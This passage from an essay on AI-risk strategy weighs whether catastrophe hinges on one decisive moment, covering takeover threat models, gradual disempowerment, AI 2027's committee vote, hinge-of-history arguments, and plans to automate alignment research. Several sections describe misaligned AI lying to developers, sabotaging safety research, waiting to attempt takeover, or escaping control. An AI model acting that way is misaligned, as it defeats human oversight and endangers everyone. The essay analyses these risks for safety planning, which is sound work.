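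A first critical try may also be followed by others, as Carlsmith notes, since developers can go on to build a still more powerful system. The need to succeed the first time therefore doesn't show that one event decides the outcome. Suppose developers build twenty systems in turn, all able to take over, and each has an independent 2% chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is about 33%. Each of the twenty is a critical try, yet making any one perfectly safe lowers the total by little more than one percentage point. Focusing on a single system looks much better if the first one carries most of the risk, perhaps because developers who have succeeded once know how to do it again.

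### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the argument for a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, replies that this holds only if superintelligence differs so sharply from existing AI that studying existing AI teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, Collier argues, developers will have more than one shot. Collier also complains that the book barely defends fast takeoff. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and the level of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but Collier doesn't believe him.

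*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, defends the book on this point. The AI in the book's takeover story can't improve itself much, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that the danger doesn't require it. The reply agrees that slow progress and practice on weaker systems are good. But it argues that a weak AI's failed takeover attempt gives developers experience only with a related, probably easier problem, not with an AI that would have succeeded. It compares this to deflecting an asteroid detected late. Engineers have learned much that is relevant from earlier space missions, but they get only one real attempt.

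The asteroid comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because asteroids don't arrive in order of slightly increasing size. If they did, engineers facing a large one would have recently deflected another almost as large.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a better reason to expect a break, in a passage that appears in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The AI that has to be safe correctly sees killing everyone as a realistic option, while an AI that developers can safely test does not. Capability can therefore rise smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. For example, if a series of misaligned systems would attempt a takeover only with at least a 90% chance of success, systems with a 60%, 75% and 85% chance would all behave well, but one with a 90% chance would attempt a takeover. This requires systems that are patient and good at judging their chances.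 If some are rash, they will try too early, and developers will get the practice that Collier expects. We can't tell from continuity in capabilities which of these will happen.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly friendly review, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares often limit their thesis to AI built with techniques like today's. Researchers could find a better technique before anyone builds the critical system, and gradual progress gives them more time to do so.

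The philosopher William MacAskill questions a different part of the argument in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Defenders of the book call current safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asks how they can be so confident that all of it together is insufficient, including the help of near-human AI and any time gained by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. He thinks the risk of AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, and favours doing many things that each help a little.

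Another commenter asked the opposite question, why anyone should be confident that the work is sufficient. But neither side needs such confidence to decide what to do next, because reducing the risk by even a few percentage points is worthwhile unless it displaces something better.

### Catastrophe without a takeover attempt

The dispute so far concerns AI systems that seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power and their capabilities never increase suddenly.

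They start by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People deliberately steer these systems when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to function, which may matter more. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies need workers and customers, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

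If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, this dependence weakens step by step:

1. Companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete companies that keep people in charge.
2. People and employers expect more automation, so they invest less in human skills, and this makes further automation more attractive.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, workers have less to spend, and strikes lose their force.
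4. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to represent their citizens.
5. AI companies use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse the earlier steps.

In the milder outcome, people remain rich in absolute terms but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because a well-aligned system can still replace a worker when its owner tells it to.

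In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, whose results hardly depend on which agents take part. For example, if one company refuses to let AI make its decisions, a competitor takes its customers and automation continues. Because removing any single participant changes little, it is hard to identify a decisive company or choice.

It isn't clear that the decline would be complete. Pensioners already live well without working, because they own assets and vote. Governments have also overruled competitive pressure before, as when they took children out of factories. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment view reply that past reforms came from states that needed their people, and that AI would remove that need. This is a serious reply but hard to test, because by their own account no society has ever been able to do without human labour.

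Kasirzadeh sets a more violent illustration in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, and surveillance has worn down trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can no longer coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario does contain an abrupt event, the cyberattack, but a society that fragile could collapse from many other shocks. If a large enough shock has a 20% chance of occurring each year, preventing the cyberattack would delay the collapse by about five years on average. That delay could be valuable if people use it to repair the underlying weakness. Otherwise, a different shock would trigger the collapse later.

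The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's case is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Humanity recovered from the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that such shocks are unrecoverable.

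### A point of no return that nobody notices

Those who think catastrophe would depend on a single moment can reply that even a gradual decline must pass a point after which people can no longer avert catastrophe. If people can still recover control in 2035 but can't in 2060, their last chance must come somewhere in between.

There may in some sense be a last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it need not be a single event. The probability of recovery might fall from 90% to 5% over twenty-five years without dropping more than a few percentage points in any one year. We could place the point of no return in the year the probability drops below 10% or the year it drops below 1%. These dates would be years apart, and nothing special would happen in either year.

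Waiting is risky even if nobody can recognise the point of no return. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in any of the next twenty years. Each year of delay then adds five percentage points to the chance of acting too late. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't identify a meeting to attend or a decision to influence. It favours work that is useful whenever the point comes over work concentrated on that moment.

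A measurable stand-in would be more useful. For example, governments could agree to review their tax systems and voting rules if labour's share of income fell below some level. But the warning might look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues expect the milder form of disempowerment to come with rapid growth and apparent prosperity, which could hide the shift in power.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, expect society to drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control once something sets it off. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Their study excludes gradual disempowerment, but it separates two things that the idea of a single "point of no return" combines. Society enters the vulnerable state gradually,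 and this does not by itself make catastrophe unavoidable, while the catalyst may be sudden and hard to foresee. They mostly recommend measures that address the vulnerable state, namely giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it, and preparing emergency plans. These measures can help even if nobody can predict the catalyst.

### How abrupt AI progress has been

Broad measures of AI capability have risen quite steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An undated Epoch AI page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, reports that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That is a large change in the rate of growth, which is different from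 a sudden leap in capability.

Scores on a single benchmark can rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

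Steady progress can produce such jumps when a task has many steps and every one must succeed. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a twenty-step task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Taking over the world would presumably involve many steps too, so an AI's chance of success could go from negligible to high while a broad index rises at its usual pace. So steady growth on the index is weaker evidence against a sudden danger than it appears.

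The more direct question is whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Whether it happens depends on three links:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
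- how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms do
- how much research effort grows when AI capabilities improve

Multiplying the strengths of the links gives the strength of the whole loop. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If it is below 1, the effect shrinks with each round and dies out unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

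Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of the first link at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the second, measured in points on Epoch's index, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third link must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least about 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%.

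By these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.6. A 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 6%, then about 3%, and so on until the effect fades. AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough to keep the acceleration going by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the estimate is fragile. It rests on AI engineers' reported productivity gains, which are hard to interpret. Technical workers in one survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's documentation for one model gives roughly 4 times. The 9% also seems to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster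 than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort yields less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

Crossing the threshold need not be dramatic either. A loop with a strength of 1.02 behaves almost like one with a strength of 0.98 at first, and companies might learn only later that they had crossed it. The loop could also weaken again, ending the acceleration, if human judgment, computing power for experiments or good data became scarce. AI could also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other things. A decisive strategic advantage would require broad abilities, such as persuasion, military planning and running factories, so a fast loop confined to research would support the first premise of the single-moment argument but not the second.

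Even people who expect a strong feedback loop disagree about how much it would speed up progress. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion. The pace in his best guess would badly strain any government but still leave time for more than one decision, so a plan that depends entirely on a single day would suit it poorly.

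### The fork in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains perhaps the best-known example of a single decisive moment. A fictional American company called OpenBrain has automated its research. Its staff discover that their most capable AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment. The news leaks and causes a public outcry. A committee of company leaders and government officials must vote on whether to continue with this AI or go back to a weaker model.

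In the ending where the committee presses on, the AI spreads through the government and the military, builds a robot economy and kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the ending where the committee slows down, outside researchers help build an aligned superintelligence, and the world prospers.

For the vote to matter this much, several things must already be true when the committee meets:

- Someone has found evidence of misalignment before the AI is able to take control, and the evidence has reached the committee.
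- The committee has real power over the AI, including any copies of it.
- Its members are willing to choose either way, although the evidence is speculative, China is only a few months behind, and they would lose power themselves by slowing down.

A vote to slow down then has to be followed by further successes:

- OpenBrain shuts the AI down before it can escape or sabotage its successor.
- The American lead lasts until a safer system is ready.
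- Researchers learn in that time how to align a superintelligence and how to check that they have done it.
- The committee, which now controls the superintelligence, uses it for everyone's benefit.
- China's superintelligence, which is misaligned, accepts a deal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these five later successes are 80%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 90%, each given the ones before it. Slowing down would then end well about 15% of the time. If racing ends well 5% of the time, the vote changes the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points. That is an enormous effect for one meeting, but far smaller than if the vote alone decided between extinction and prosperity. The vote would matter less if racing were safer than the scenario assumes, or if the world had other ways to recover from a bad decision.

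The AI Futures Project has itself questioned some of these conditions in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which explores a version where the misaligned AI does not "go down without a fight". The original scenario could still hold if the AI were brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or if the committee decided and acted before the AI found out. Both are possible, but the result would then depend on the AI's weaknesses or the committee's secrecy as much as on the vote.

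The newer scenario also gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind, which seemed more realistic by early 2026. This makes a vote at one company much less decisive, because the others may face the same decision within weeks. If all three companies must slow down, and each independently has a 60% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is only about 22%. An agreement among them, or a government that can bind all three, would be worth more than influence over any single committee.

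The format of *AI 2027* also exaggerates the importance of the fork. *AI 2027* says that it aims at "predictive accuracy" and is not recommending anything, but it is written with two endings, so it needs a point where they divide. In reality, there might be dozens of smaller decisions instead, or a committee might compromise and meet again the following month.

Someone who still takes the scenario's fork seriously would find little to do on the day, since hardly anyone will take part in the decision, so the useful work comes earlier. Employees need a safe way to report what they find, outside researchers need access to the most capable models, and the company needs a weaker model it can fall back on without losing most of its business. Better security would also help, because in the scenario China has narrowed the gap by stealing OpenBrain's best model, and the committee votes under that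 pressure.

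## Whether there is a critical period, and whether to save effort for it

Plans built around a decisive event usually assume a critical period, a limited time in which effort counts for much more than before or after. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought humanity was in one, writing in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". He expected humanity to survive its most dangerous period if people act wisely over the next few centuries, but he gave little argument for this view. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) concluded that the hinge claim is quite unlikely to be true in the form that matters for decisions.

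MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good that a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time, rather than invested in the market or in recruiting more altruists. His question is therefore whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. A donor who cares about the next billion years loses almost nothing by waiting two centuries, so the case for waiting is strong unless present opportunities are exceptionally good.

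Under this definition, people need knowledge as well as opportunity to be influential. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. An AI safety funder is in much the same position if they live in a decisive year but can't tell which problem matters.

### The argument from a low prior

MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption to estimate how likely it is, before looking at any evidence, that we are among the most influential people ever. The assumption is roughly that people should think of themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, the chance is more like one in a million trillion.

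Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it has to be strong. Suppose humanity will last a thousand centuries, one of which is the most influential. Before we consider any evidence, each century has a 0.1% chance of being that century, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose we then observe something, such as a powerful new technology, that is 100 times as likely in the most influential century as in any other. Multiplying the odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives 100 to 999, a chance of about 9%. With a Bayes factor of 3, the chance would be about 0.3%.

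MacAskill says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. He doesn't see how the arguments for a critical period could be that strong, because they are informal, mostly concern future events, and had received little criticism from outsiders when he wrote.

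Human error also limits how strong these arguments can be. If people in ordinary centuries wrongly conclude that theirs is the decisive one 1% of the time, then our reaching that conclusion has a Bayes factor of at most 100. MacAskill gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He also suspects that people like himself are biased, because they want the world to do more about extinction risk and so it suits them if others believe that the risk is high.

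But a donor only needs to know how this century compares with the times to which the donor can pass on money, not whether it is the most influential of all time. MacAskill accepts this and considers a weaker claim about the next thousand years, which he also finds unlikely. The weaker claim is much easier to support, though. If we compare whole centuries, this one starts with a one in ten chance of being the most influential of the next ten, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to 50%.

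His better reply is that the evidence doesn't favour this century over the next few. The strongest evidence he finds is fast economic growth, now around 3.5% a year. Growth like this can't last, because even at 2% a year, the world economy in 10,000 years would have to produce 10^19 times its present output for every atom in the galaxy. So we live in a short, unusual period in which people are likely to discover dangerous technologies faster than at other times. That is a reason to expect the most influential time to fall within the next few millennia, but 2300 might fit as well as 2030. An argument for a critical period in the next decade or two needs more specific evidence, namely forecasts of AI.

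### Mogensen's reply

MacAskill assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this changes the subject, since Parfit and others think the present is decisive because humanity may not survive. If we knew that we were at the hinge of history in MacAskill's sense, we would also know that humanity won't go extinct soon, so reducing extinction risk this century would not be urgent.

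Mogensen's repair is to assume only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This changes the prior a great deal. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, which can be much higher than one divided by the expected value of N. Suppose N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. The expected value of 1/N is halfway between 10% and 0.1%, or about 5%. The expected value of N is 505, and one divided by 505 is about 0.2%.

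Short futures therefore dominate the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Raising it to one in ten would still take very strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, so the reply weakens MacAskill's argument without making a critical period likely. The higher prior also comes almost entirely from futures in which humanity ends soon and few people come after us. Those futures give a donor a reason to spend now, because nobody would be left to use the savings.

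MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, thought slavery was natural, and didn't know about most threats to humanity's survival. We would be glad if this person had saved money for us to spend. Even the altruists of 1970 lacked the idea of nuclear winter and most of population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people. Growing knowledge has made each generation more influential than earlier ones, so we should expect our successors to be more influential than we are.

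Mogensen finds the distinction between spending and investing too unclear to support this. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and it is hard to see why these belong in different categories. The trend also doesn't settle whether to spend or invest, because the good that people can do by investing may have risen as fast as the good they can do by spending.

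The trend has an exception in AI safety, because knowledge helps later people only if they can still use it. If an AI system takes over in 2035, people in 2050 may know exactly how it should have been trained but be unable to act on that knowledge.

### How long a change has to last

A critical period is also of little use if the changes people make in it soon disappear. If a change has a constant probability *r* of being undone each year, it lasts 1/*r* years on average and has about an e^(−*rt*) chance of surviving *t* years. At 1% a year, it lasts a century on average and has about a 5% chance of lasting three centuries.

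A change can also stop mattering because it would have happened anyway. Suppose a campaign gets a safety standard adopted. Each year after that, there is a 5% chance that a new government repeals it and a 15% chance that the government would have adopted it that year without the campaign. The two rates add up to 20%, so the campaign makes a difference for about five years on average.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney builds this into a model of whether to spend $1 million on reducing existential risk or on public health in poor countries. The health programmes yield 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending on existential risk slightly raises the chance that civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and this effect then continues until an event cancels it. That event could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation or, had humanity died out, the rise of another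 intelligent species in its place.

Tarsney chooses most of his numbers to be unfavourable to work on the far future. He assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14. His results depend heavily on whether people settle other stars.

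| Assumption | Existential risk work is better if *r* is below | Average time until a cancelling event |
|---|---|---|
| People settle other stars | 0.0135% a year | about 7,400 years |
| People stay on Earth | 0.0000012% a year | about 83 million years |
| People stay on Earth, with more optimistic figures for the effect of the money and the value of the future | 0.6% a year | about 170 years |

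The last row assumes that $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion and that the future solar system supports 100 times as much value as today. Reasonable people could accept either set of figures, but the required persistence differs between them by a factor of about 500,000.

Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for the far future. If *r* is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the average duration is 505 years, whereas using the average rate of about 5% would give only 20. The 0.1% case dominates the average, much as short futures dominate Mogensen's calculation. Tarsney finds that a one in a thousand chance of space settlement, combined with a one in a thousand chance that *r* is then at most one in a million a year, makes the existential risk work at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities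 of enormous benefits.

Persistence also matters for the claim that the world is in a dangerous period. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity then survives four more centuries on average, and eliminating the risk for this century alone raises that to five. If the risk is 2% in every century, eliminating it for this century raises the average from 49 to 50, which is also a gain of one century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues across a range of models that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. The case is much stronger if the risk is high now and will later fall to almost nothing, but that assumption needs its own defence.

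### Whether AI could make changes permanent

In Tarsney's model, cancelling events always remain possible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove many of their causes. Institutions now drift away from their purposes because leaders die, successors reinterpret the founding texts, and rivals overthrow them. An institution run by AI systems could keep exact copies of its goals in many places and correct any errors in them. If it was unclear how the goals applied to a new situation, the institution could restart a copy of an original AI and ask. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if such an institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

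This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that persists for a very long time. It requires developers who can give AI systems stable goals, and a ruler or coalition strong enough to keep out every challenger. Neither is certain. But if lock-in does happen, a present effort needs to last only until then to have a lasting effect. Suppose a norm against using AI to seize power has a 5% chance of disappearing each year. It has about a 46% chance of surviving for 15 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for a century. Work on the norm could therefore have a permanent effect if lock-in comes in 15 years, but the norm will almost certainly have disappeared if lock-in takes a century.

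MacAskill later gave more weight to this possibility. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argued that events this century could have effects that last indefinitely, even if humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover. These effects could come from AI-run institutions, from people keeping power because they no longer die of old age, or from people choosing the values of the beings who succeed them. This argument is in tension with his earlier conclusion about influence, though he can consistently believe that lock-in is possible and doubt that it will happen in our lifetimes.

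If later generations will know much better than we do what is valuable, as his argument about moral progress suggests, the best use of a critical period may be to stop anyone, including us, from locking in their present values.

### Early work and late work

Someone who is sure that a critical period is coming still has to decide what to do before it. Ord considered this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He began with the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful. A researcher who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation was more important. Someone who starts later knows more about the threat and wastes less effort.

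Four other considerations favour early work:

- **Setting a course.** If a field is training the wrong kind of specialist, it is better to find out before it has trained hundreds of them.
- **Self-improvement.** A skill or a well-run organisation is useful for longer if people acquire it sooner.
- **Growth.** Money earns returns, and new members of a movement recruit others. Ord thought that an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
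- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in sequence, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If a research programme has eight stages that take a year each, quadrupling the staff won't finish it in two years.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that it required a head start of only a couple of years. Overall, he recommended general work for the next decade, such as building the movement and setting priorities, followed by more research on specific risks. He guessed that specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. He allowed for some early technical research, mainly because it would attract other scientists and show whether the risk was credible.

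Ord's advice depended on forecasts. Surveyed experts gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 according to the most prominent researchers, so he assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for general work has now ended, so under his schedule effort should shift towards direct research today, even if the forecasts had not changed.

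Ord still doesn't think everyone should plan for the next few years. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, he gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought, he argues that the evidence can't narrow this range and that people working on AI safety should plan as a group, with a portfolio of work for different dates. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he favoured a balance.

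Which work is most valuable depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to build and so looks more valuable if AGI is far off. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques look most valuable if AGI is near. The paper also warns against postponing work suited to long timelines until short timelines have proved wrong, because some of it has to start early.

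### How fast to spend the money

Funders face a version of the same problem. Earlier models of patient philanthropy mostly favoured investing now to spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool for the narrower goal of making AGI go well. Money left unspent when AGI arrives does little for that goal, so AGI's arrival acts as a deadline, though nobody knows the date. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated the actual rate at 3% or less. In most cases, their best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

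A much simpler model shows why the date matters so much. A funder has $100 million, which doubles in a decade if invested. AGI arrives either in ten years or in twenty, and the quality of the outcome depends on all the research that the funder has paid for by then. Each doubling of that research is worth the same amount. Under these assumptions, the best share to spend in the first decade is twice the chance that AGI arrives at the end of it:

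| Chance that AGI arrives in ten years | Best spending in the first decade |
|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million |
| 30% | $60 million |
| 50% or more | $100 million |

A funder who changes a forecast from 10% to 30% should therefore triple current spending. Forecasts of AGI have often moved that much within a few years. The result also depends on the investment return and on how quickly extra research loses value. If the field has too few good researchers, spending faster may mostly raise salaries.

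One EA Forum commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that the heaviest spending in the fuller model starts after the single most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether something was wrong with the model. Spending that late can make sense if resources are growing quickly. Suppose a movement's resources grow by 20% a year and there is a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives first. Waiting one more year multiplies expected resources by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so waiting is still better. But a movement can't count on growing by 20% a year, and the calculation ignores work that has to happen in sequence. The same commenter thought the model's 2% yearly discount for existential risks other than AI was far too high. A lower discount would make waiting more attractive.

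### Leaving most of the research to AI

The largest current bet on a critical period is that AI systems will do most AI safety research in a short period just before or during takeoff. If a thousand copies of an AI can each work as well as a good researcher, the work of today's few safety researchers will soon be a small part of the total. In that case, people should concentrate on making sure those AI systems are trustworthy and work on safety rather than on more powerful AI.

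OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To make sure the first system was safe, the team planned to use AI to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

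Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share. This shows a weakness in saving effort for later, because a company will have the most profitable uses for its computing power just when the safety team is supposed to get a large part of it. We can't tell from these events whether the technical plan would have worked.

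Carlsmith gives a more general version of the bet in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up AI research. In the other, AI helps make AI safer, for example through alignment research, better tests for danger, and better ways to verify agreements to slow down. The second loop has to keep up with the first, or at least restrain it. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal with safety but could not yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people are taking. This period could be long or short, and slowing AI development during it would give people more time to use it.

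The length of the period matters even if AI systems work very quickly. Suppose AI does research ten times as fast as people, and the sweet spot lasts six months. If all the work sped up that much, those six months would produce five years of progress. If 30% of the work can't go any faster, because it consists of long experiments or decisions that people insist on making themselves, the overall speed-up is only about 2.7 times, and the six months produce about sixteen months of progress. Ord's point about serial depth is therefore more important for this plan than it was in 2014. People can shorten the slow part in advance by designing experiments, preparing ways to check the results, and agreeing on who may decide what.

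### Whether flawed AI researchers would corrupt the work

The most serious objection is that the plan relies on AI systems to determine whether AI systems are reliable. If the first automated researchers are misaligned, they might do poor work on safety while doing excellent work on capabilities, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage, or they might design successors that share their goals. He also worries that people won't be able to evaluate the research, and that AI systems capable enough to do it may be capable enough to escape.

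The plan can fail even without sabotage. Suppose automated researchers produce a thousand results, 5% of them are wrong in ways that are hard to see, and human reviewers catch 80% of the errors. About 1% of the remaining results are wrong. If the argument that a new system is safe depends on fifty of them, the chance that all fifty are sound is only about 60%. A saboteur would make this worse by placing errors where the reviewers are least likely to look.

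Supporters of the plan can reply that checking a result is often easier than discovering it. If an AI proposes a method for detecting lies in other models, people can train models to lie, apply the method, and count how many lies it catches, without trusting the AI that invented it. This works well for research with measurable results, but much less well for conceptual questions, which may matter most. One such question is whether a method that works on today's models would still work on a much more capable one.

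Another reply is that the first automated researchers don't have to be superintelligent or perfectly aligned, only trustworthy enough to help align slightly better ones. The Superalignment team tested one part of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, which stood in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. With the team's best method for language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its own full ability. GPT-4 wasn't trying to deceive its supervisor, so the test is better evidence about honest mistakes than about sabotage.

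Developers can also limit what a flawed AI researcher could do. They can have weaker but more trusted models monitor its work, give the same problem to differently trained systems and compare the answers, and deny it access to the training of its successors. Each of these helps unless the systems share the same flaws, which is quite possible if they learned from similar data. Human researchers also make mistakes, and may be too slow. The plan looks best if people would otherwise face the same AI systems with much less safety research done, and worst if it persuades a company to build a dangerous system it didn't have to build.

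A short pause at the right time would make checking easier. Bostrom (2026) examines when to develop superintelligence from the standpoint of people who already exist, many of whom will die of ageing or disease without better technology. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Most of the delay would then come when researchers have the actual system to study, and perhaps its help. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause would also require a developer that is able to stop when it is closest to its goal, and rivals that don't use the time to overtake it.

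## Pivotal acts: one actor changes the situation

A developer that pauses just before building superintelligence gains little if a rival continues. One proposed solution is a pivotal act, a deliberate action by one actor that greatly raises the chance of a good long-run outcome, usually by using powerful AI. In the most debated version, the first developer with such an AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI's leaders long thought that a good future would probably depend on something like this. They now campaign for an international halt to AI development instead.

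### A deliberately strict definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the idea in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an article for the reference site Arbital. An action qualifies if it will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and few do. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market, because the world would still be about as likely to build a hostile superintelligence. Making some people far smarter than anyone now alive could qualify, and so could a limited AI that stops hostile superintelligences from arising. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case.

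Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. He worries that researchers will attract support by talking about human extinction and then work on comfortable topics that are only one of many influences on it. The study of unemployed truck drivers mentioned earlier is one example. Another is an AI so tightly confined that it can only prove theorems people chose in advance, while a computer checks each proof and then deletes it. This AI would be very safe, and its owners could argue that it advances mathematics, which helps alignment research, but many mathematicians already contribute in the same way. Yudkowsky accepts that someone might think of a brilliant use for it, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority.

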